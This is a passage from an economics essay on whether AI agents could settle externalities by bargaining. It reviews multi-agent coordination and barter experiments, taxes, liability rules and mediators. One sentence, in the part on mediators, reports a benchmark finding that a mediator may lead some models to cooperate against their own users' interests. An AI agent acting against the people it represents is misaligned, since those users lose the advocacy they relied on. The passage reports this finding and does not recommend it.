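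The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a job that had just succeeded on server A. With four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose A, and about six jobs finished while B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more but favoured the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the group would have averaged 7.4 finished jobs. Telling agents from two of the models that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

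Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The same prompts appeared equally often in both arrangements, so only the grouping differed. The table shows the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
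|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

For Sol and Gemini, this is strong evidence that the shared input caused much of the loss. Agents running the same model on the same prompt choose each option with the same probability, so when the model strongly prefers one option, most of the agents choose it. Different numbers gave agents running those two models a basis for choosing differently. Haiku agents ignored the numbers and spread out only when the researchers gave them an explicit rule for using them.

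This matters for Krier's proposal because millions of households may rely on agents from a few companies. Hayek's case for markets depends on people acting on different knowledge, and much of that benefit disappears if their agents all react to the same public information in the same way. The server test is an extreme case because its nine agents also had identical histories, whereas real users' agents would know different things about their users. But the agents on the two roads still moved together, even though they had different travel histories and slightly different attitudes to delay.

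Giving agents different information can help even if they all run the same model. In groups of 20 agents on the two roads, travel time averaged 95 minutes when every agent was warned, 71 when none were, and 65 when only five were. A city could therefore reduce congestion by sending different messages to different agents, though drivers might object if they found out. The road study did not test whether mixing models would also help.

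### Barter without money

The experiments so far had no market. In an experiment described in a newsletter essay on whether AI agents will need money, Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and a preference for a different one, then let the agents trade in pairs over several rounds. Two agents traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Barter needs two parties who each want what the other has. If the experimenter assigns wishes at random in a group of 12, on average only about one agent will want a good whose owner wants its good in return. The others have to accept goods they don't want and pass them on, which takes planning across several trades. Adding a central planner or letting agents issue IOUs improved the results only slightly, and the agents never began to use the IOUs as money.

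When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, every agent got what it wanted, and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of agents. This is encouraging for Krier's proposal, in which agents would use money from the start. But the exchange ran without friction, and in a run with eight agents its prices never moved. Its success is better evidence for a well-designed marketplace than for haggling. The goods were also private, so no trade harmed anyone outside it.

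### What the experiments left out

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five agents share a fishery and vote on rules that bind the whole group. The agents write these rules as short computer programs, which can fine agents for catching too much, move resources between them, or expel a member. When the fishery couldn't support all five, the agents readily drafted rules to expel someone but almost always voted them down. Such a rule might have saved the group, but many people would also have refused to pass it.

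The table shows which parts of a Coasean bargain each setting allowed. It leaves out the contract experiments with CT-Bench because they involved only two agents at a time.

| Setting | Could agents pay each other? | Did they hold defined rights? | Could they make binding deals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | No | No, any agent could cancel any job | No |
| Software release | No | Only in their instructions | No |
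| Clinic | No | Priority went to medical need | No |
| Shared dinner or trip | Only by splitting a trip's cost unevenly | Only in the house rules, where agents had them | No |
| Two roads | No | No | No |
| Two servers | No | No | No |
| Barter | Only on the exchange | Yes, each owned a good | They could swap goods and, in one version, issue IOUs |
| Fishery | Only through rules | Set by vote | Yes, if a vote passed |

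Defined rights may matter least of the three missing features. In *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, Bar-Gill and Engel (2015) had pairs of people bargain over a good that one valued more than the other. Both knew the values, and the experimenters enforced any contract. The rules protected the owner in some pairs but let the second person take the good in others. About 75% of pairs reached an efficient deal with or without this protection, because an unprotected owner could pay the other person not to take the good. The agents sharing a computing budget might also have coped without ownership if they could have paid each other and made binding promises. But with 16 agents, protecting everyone from everyone else could take 120 separate contracts, one for each pair.

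An experiment that rules out payment can't refute a claim about what people achieve by paying each other. But the poor results on the roads and servers cast doubt on another assumption of the theorem, that the parties pursue gains they could easily have. Without anyone else's agreement, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes, and an agent at the crowded server A could have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to certainty by moving to the idle server B. An agent that overlooks gains like these may also overlook a good deal, though an explicit offer is probably harder to miss. In two-party price bargaining, agents closed about 94% of worthwhile deals.

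The computing budget case is a bigger problem for Krier's argument because the agents could talk freely and some of their users were willing to give way. Still, the agents may have failed partly because tokens had no price. Nadia's agent could tell the others that her tests mattered more than Omar's, but it couldn't show this by paying for his tokens.

The coordinator also had the advantage that its users described their needs honestly, which a real planner's users might not do. Rosa admitted that Friday would be fine. If she had known that tokens went to whoever sounded most urgent, she would have had a reason to say she needed them tonight.

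### A direct test

A direct test of the Coase theorem has to check whether bargaining is efficient and whether it leads to the same outcome no matter who starts with the rights. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) calls these claims the efficiency thesis and the invariance thesis.

Researchers could adapt the computing budget for this purpose by letting users own tokens, giving them enough cash to trade, and having software carry out every agreed sale. Suppose a million tokens is worth $3 to Nadia, $2 to Viktor, $0.50 to Omar and $0.20 to Rosa, up to the number each can use. The 100 million tokens have the highest total value, $272, when Nadia gets 72 million and Viktor gets 28 million.

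| Who owns the tokens at first | Value if nobody trades | Value after efficient trade |
|---|---|---|
| Each user owns a quarter | $142.50 | $272 |
| Nadia owns them all | $216 | $272 |
| Rosa owns them all | $18 | $272 |

If the agents know each other's values and the theorem describes them well, they should finish the same jobs in every row, for a total value close to $272, and only the payments should differ. Researchers could then change one condition at a time. They could test Krier's main claim by limiting agents to 2, 20 or 200 messages. If the total levelled off well below $272 as the limit rose, something other than limited communication would be keeping it down. Hiding the values would show how much private information reduces the total. Running the same market with one model and then with several would show whether copies of one model trade worse than a mixture.

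A token market can't test for holdouts, because a buyer doesn't need any particular seller. To test for them, the researchers could add an upgrade that stops all jobs for the night and requires every user's consent, then raise the number of users from 4 to 16 to 100.

The agents would need a formal way to make offers, separate from ordinary conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that a structured procedure raised the agreement rate in two-party negotiations from about 97% for one model and 93% for another to 100% for both. They also report a failed task in which three agents tried to divide goods fairly and succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Experiments with larger groups may therefore need a lot of preliminary work.

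Experiments on bargaining among AI agents should also have people play the same game for comparison. Bar-Gill and Engel cite a review of 2,052 human bargaining pairs in which 31% of outcomes were inefficient, though some of those experiments deliberately added transaction costs. Agents that reached efficient deals 85% of the time would fall short of the full efficiency that the Coase theorem predicts, but they might still do better than people.

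The researchers would need real users with their own money at stake, as Anthropic had in *Project Deal*, and would have to ask them afterwards whether they endorsed the results. In the last row of the table, Nadia has to buy nearly three-quarters of the budget from Rosa, who barely needs it. Even if the trade were perfectly efficient, Nadia might still question why Rosa owned the tokens in the first place.

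## Bargaining compared with taxes, rules and mediators

A bargain that misses some of its possible gains may still be better than the available alternatives. Coase objected to comparing laissez-faire with an ideal world. He wanted economists to start from something close to the existing situation and judge whether a proposed change would make it better or worse overall. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, asks whether the theorem could be read more modestly, as a claim that property rights do better than some reasonable alternative. For disputes that AI agents might settle by bargaining, the alternatives include an official's decision, a tax, damages set by a court, and a mediator that proposes the deal.

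### An official who knows only the averages

Suppose a neighbour has a right to quiet that is worth *c* to her, and running a factory for a night is worth *v* to its owner. The owner needs her permission, so she is the seller and the owner is the buyer. As in the standard buyer-and-seller example, *c* and *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own value.

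An official who knows only that the factory owner's gain and the neighbour's loss each average 1/2 has no basis for deciding whether the factory should run, because the expected net gain from letting it run is zero. The best voluntary bargaining produces an expected net gain of 9/64, which is 84% of the maximum of 1/6. By Coase's test, bargaining is clearly better, even though it is inefficient.

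The official does much better when the average profit and average loss are far apart. In the earlier case where the owner had the right to make noise, his profit was between 80 and 120 and the neighbour's loss was between 110 and 190. Ordering the factory to shut would achieve 99.9% of the possible gains, compared with about 96% for a voluntary sale at a fixed price of 120. But the owner would lose 100 on average, without compensation.

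Even when the averages are equal, the official can tax the factory instead of deciding whether it runs. If the owner has to pay a tax of 1/2 to run it, he will do so only when *v* is above 1/2. Those nights are worth 3/4 to him on average and cost the neighbour 1/2, for a net gain of 1/4. They make up half of all nights, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. The official needs no more information than before, because the tax uses what the owner knows. Bargaining still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

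An official can also help bargaining by guessing who values a right more and giving it to them at the start. Segal and Whinston show that in a simple two-person dispute, giving the right to the person whose expected value for it is higher minimises the subsidy that fully efficient bargaining would need.

### When a tax and a bargain meet

Coase objected to taxing harm mainly because someone other than the polluter may be able to avoid it more cheaply. In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device to prevent the smoke costs $90, but the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. If the factory faces a $100 tax, it will install the device, which costs $50 more than the cheapest solution. Coase suggested also taxing the residents for the costs their presence imposes on the factory, but he doubted that anyone could learn people's preferences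 in enough detail to make such a system accurate.

Agents could solve this problem by bargaining on top of the tax. The factory might pay the residents $65 to move, which would end both the damage and the tax. The factory would save $25 compared with installing the device, and the residents would be $25 better off.

Bargaining can also make a correctly set tax lead to a worse outcome. Suppose running a factory is worth 200 to the owner and costs the neighbour 150, so it should run. With a tax of 150, it does run, and the owner keeps 50. But the neighbour would pay up to 150 for quiet, and the owner would accept anything above 50. If they agree on 100, each gains 50, but the factory shuts and the treasury loses 150 in tax, a net loss of 50 to society. People rarely arrange such deals today, but cheap AI agents could make them common. A government could prevent this by giving the neighbour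 the 150 as compensation, since she would then have no reason to pay for quiet.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their value

The full gain of 1/6 is possible without outside money if people give up the right to refuse. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a scheme of this kind in 1979. Maskin (1994) notes in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* that a government could use it to restore efficiency, but that one side might end up worse off than with no agreement.

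In the factory example, both sides report their values, and the factory runs if the owner's figure is higher. Each side's payment depends on the average effect of its report on the other side. When the owner reports *v*, the factory runs with probability *v*, and the neighbour's loss on those nights averages *v*/2. His report therefore costs her *v*²/2 on average. Charging him that amount makes him weigh her loss as if it were his own, so he does best to tell the truth. The same reasoning applies to her report. If the two sides are to share the average gain equally, the owner pays the neighbour

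1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2,

whether or not the factory runs.

If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.3, the factory runs and the owner pays the neighbour 0.525, which leaves him 0.275 better off and her 0.225 better off. If *v* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.6, the factory stays shut, but he still pays her 0.09. An owner's expected gain is *v*²/2 − 1/12, so he expects to lose if *v* is below about 0.41. A neighbour expects to lose if *c* is above about 0.59. The scheme can exceed the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for voluntary bargaining because it does not let these people refuse to take part, as they otherwise would.

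Yet both sides would have agreed to the scheme before they knew their values, because each would have expected to gain 1/12. Maskin similarly defends total gains as a standard, supposing that over time people sometimes cause externalities and are sometimes affected by them. A household that joined the scheme for 20 small disputes, with new values each time, would have about a 95% chance of coming out ahead, and after 100 disputes it would be almost certain to. People might therefore gain more by consenting once to a rule than by keeping the right to refuse each deal.

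This works only if nobody can choose which disputes to enter. Otherwise, an agent could check its user's value before each dispute and withdraw whenever the user expected to lose, which would bring back the original limit. The argument also fails for people whose values don't vary. An owner whose *v* was 0.2 every time would lose about 0.06 per dispute, however many there were. Whoever designs the payments also has to know how likely each value is.

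Maskin proposes another form of compulsion, which requires the government to know less. In one example, many beekeepers live beside many apple-growers, and every bee pollinates everyone's trees. Each grower would like the others to pay for more bees. Maskin would let the two groups write a contract, then have the government charge the contract's fee to any grower who didn't sign. The parties set the fee, so the government needn't know what pollination is worth. In the same way, a factory could collect $200 from each of the 10,000 residents who wanted cleaner air, and none could free ride.

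Growers would sign Maskin's contract, but some would wish it didn't exist. By his figures, growers pay an average of 0.375 each for the extra bees, and about three in eight value those bees at less than that. They sign because a grower who stays out pays even more. Maskin also assumes the parties will choose the contract with the largest total gain, but acknowledges that a large group may need institutions or traditions to settle on it.

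### Three ways to protect a right

The law can limit the right to refuse in some situations and keep it in others. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, nobody can take a right without paying a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the right by paying an amount that a court or another public body sets. An inalienable right can't be sold even if both sides want the sale. The same house can have all three protections. Its owner can normally refuse to sell, but the government can force a sale to build a road, and the law won't recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

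| Protection | Problem it addresses | What somebody must know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale only by consent | Officials can't tell what the right is worth to its holder | Who holds the right | Bluffing and holdouts block good deals |
| Taking for a set payment | Holders exaggerate or hold out | Roughly how much harm the taking does | People who value the right most get too little |
| No sale | Sales hurt outsiders, or sellers regret them | That most such sales do harm | The ban blocks sales that would help everyone |

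Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the case for forced sales with Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, and each of the 100,000 people in a nearby town would pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The land is therefore worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town. But owners may hold out for part of the extra $2 million, and townspeople may pretend not to care about parks to avoid paying. A government can avoid both problems by buying the land at an official valuation and taxing the town to pay for it.

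Bargaining can succeed and still cost more than official valuations. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that the town would have to spend $1 million to keep non-payers out of the park and $500,000 on advertising and cocktail parties to persuade the owners to be honest. The park would still be worth having, but official valuations would be the better method if they cost less than $1.5 million. AI agents might reduce the cost of persuasion, though software could also make valuations cheaper.

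Official valuations leave out what a property means to its owner. If one owner in Guidacres asks for $12,000 after his neighbours have sold identical parcels for $10,000, he may be bluffing or he may love the place. Governments usually pay the market price in either case. An agent that knew him well could tell which was true, but he would have a reason to make it argue for $12,000 even if he were bluffing.

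The payment doesn't have to be very accurate for total gains, though. Suppose the factory owner can run his machines by paying the neighbour a fixed amount *t*, and the two don't bargain. With values between 0 and 1, the expected gain is *t*(1 − *t*)/2. This is 0.125 at the best amount, 1/2, and 0.105 if a court mistakenly chooses 0.3. The mistake matters more to the neighbour, who receives 0.3 for a harm that averages 0.5. Segal and Whinston find that 1/2 is also the best amount if the two bargain afterwards, so in this example the court needn't predict whether their agents will reach a deal. With more than two parties, the best payment generally does depend on whether they can bargain.

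A ban on sales makes sense when almost any sale would do more harm than good. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if selling land to a polluter would hurt so many neighbours that no buyer could afford to compensate them, working out the exact compensation is a waste of effort. They also consider harms that nobody can price acceptably, such as the distress people feel at seeing someone sell himself into slavery. People may also want protection from their own future decisions, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

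The poor family that would accept $55,000 to live with a factory's fumes is a harder case. Banning the sale would keep the family's air clean, but the family would rather have the money. A ban also benefits some people at others' expense, and Calabresi and Melamed warn that this may be the real motive even when the stated purpose is to protect the seller. The law could instead set conditions for a valid sale. For example, it could let an agent sell a parking space on its own but require the user to approve any sale of her right to clean air.

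### Mediators that act, propose or restrict

A mediator can sometimes make cooperation safe without a court. Tewolde and colleagues let players delegate their moves to a program that acts for everyone who delegates. In their simplest game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, but a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3. Suppose the mediator cooperates only if both players delegate. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by trying to cheat, because the mediator then doesn't cooperate. Delegating is also safe if the other player stays out, since the mediator doesn't cooperate and there is no cooperator to cheat. But the mediator has to control the players' moves, and that is harder to arrange when the players are running factories than when they are playing a game.

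*GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares five remedies, including contracts and a mediator, across 1,535 games and six models. The mediator raised the rate at which models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, and contracts by only 3. Enforceable contracts worked very well in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, so the ranking may depend on the games and on how researchers build each remedy. *GT-HarmBench* suggests that a mediator may lead some models to cooperate against their own interests. A user who noticed this might switch to an agent that doesn't cooperate in such cases.

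Other mediators only propose deals, which each side can accept or reject. Erdogan and colleagues tested one that did very well when it had everyone's exact values. When it had only a rough ranking of their preferences, or even less information, the agents did better by negotiating directly. They could learn from up to eight messages, while the mediator had to base its proposal on the information it started with.

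Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, want mediators to step in earlier, when people choose their agents. They argue that these choices are themselves a game, because an agent's results depend on which agent it meets. In one example, users A and B each choose a strong model or a cheap one, and B can also add a tool that checks market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient and gives B more power. Each user does best with a cheap model whatever the other does, and B does best by adding the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, A would have received 3.91 and B 4.23.

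Madmon and Tennenholtz then use data from bargaining games among 13 older language models to calculate which models two users would choose if both knew the average results for every pairing. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. If Gemini 1.5 Flash were allowed, both users might choose it and do worse than with no restriction.

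In calculations based on past games, recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who both followed the advice raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a third of that gain. This is a reasonable argument for testing mediators, but nobody has shown that real users would choose their agents this way.

### Who sets the mediator's aims

The example with users A and B has no single best outcome. The table shows what a mediator would choose if it could control their models and the tool.

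| Mediator's aim | Choice | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Cheap models without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both better off than without a mediator | Strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Smallest gap between them | Cheap models with the tool, as without a mediator | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

To get the highest total, a mediator would only have to ban the tool, since both users would still choose cheap models. A would gain 0.72 and B would lose 0.05. A could easily compensate B, but would do so only if the mediator required it. B might also object to losing the tool it used to learn what a fair price was.

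Payments and recommendations leave the same choice open. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two users must agree on a format for their agents' messages. One format gives them 5 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each of them -2. A mediator can get both users to choose the first format by promising each a bonus of 8 for choosing it when the other user doesn't. It never has to pay, because neither user then has a reason to choose the second format. The mediator can instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which gives each user 4 on average. Both methods produce a total of 8, but only the coin toss gives the users equal average payoffs.

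The company that runs the mediator may have aims of its own. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a platform company that knows what its users like and advises the developers who build agents for them. Each developer wants to match users' tastes as closely as possible. The company also wants variety, perhaps because varied agents produce more useful training data, so it deliberately adds errors to its advice. A company that sells its own models could use the same power to restrict everyone to those models and present the restriction as mediation.

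Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that nobody end up worse off, or penalising large losses. They want mediators to explain their decisions, and they would treat outsiders, such as the companies whose tools a mediator bans, as parties to those decisions. They also recognise that markets may correct some problems without help, and that a badly designed mediator could discourage innovation.

Another option is to let the parties choose the mediator. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each player proposes a mediator, all the players vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most approvals wins. This gives the parties a real say, but it excludes outsiders affected by the outcome. A factory owner and his neighbour would both approve a mediator that turned the factory's fans towards a block of flats. Unless the tenants could vote too, they would be harmed just as they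 would be by bargaining.

### What regulators could learn from AI

Krier's case against planners assumes that they know much less than the people they govern. AI could narrow that gap, and even a little information can make a tax much better. In the factory example, suppose sensors tell the official only whether the neighbour's loss is above or below 1/2. He can then set the tax at 3/4 when it is above and 1/4 when it is below. The expected gain rises from 1/8 to 5/32, which is 94% of the maximum and more than the 84% that voluntary bargaining can achieve without the sensors. If he could measure her loss exactly, the tax would achieve the maximum. Bargaining then loses the advantage it had over an uninformed official, but this doesn't prove that a tax is better, because the two sides could also use the sensors to improve their bargaining.

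The official can't get this information just by asking the neighbour's agent, because the neighbour would want it to report a serious loss every night. Sensors can measure smoke, noise and traffic better than they can measure how much somebody minds them. AI should therefore help regulators most with physical harms to many people, where individual differences average out, and less with a quarrel over one neighbour's music. Such a quarrel is also where bargaining has to satisfy the fewest parties.

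Bargainers can also learn. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies a polluting firm and a firm downstream that deal with each other many times, neither knowing at first how profitable its options are. If they can't pay each other, the total loss from pollution grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the downstream firm can offer payments, it can learn what to offer, and the average loss per round falls towards zero. The result shows how bargainers can overcome ignorance in repeated disputes, but it doesn't solve the problem of bluffing. The polluter in the model responds to each offer by learning which choice pays best, and doesn't reject good offers to make the other firm pay more later.

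Regulators with better data could still use it badly. Coase thought that governments made mistakes because of political pressure and a lack of competition, as well as poor information. Bertrand, a CNRS researcher, points out that Coase was much more confident in judges, whom he expected to weigh the economic consequences of their decisions. By Coase's own test, judges deserve the same scrutiny as regulators, especially if they are to set the payments for taking people's rights. Some decisions could also go to local officials, who may know things that a national agency doesn't, as Klibanoff and Morduch observe in *Decentralization, Externalities and Efficiency*. A town council could set a noise charge using its own sensors and change it if residents complained, but a factory that employed half the town might still get the charge it wanted.
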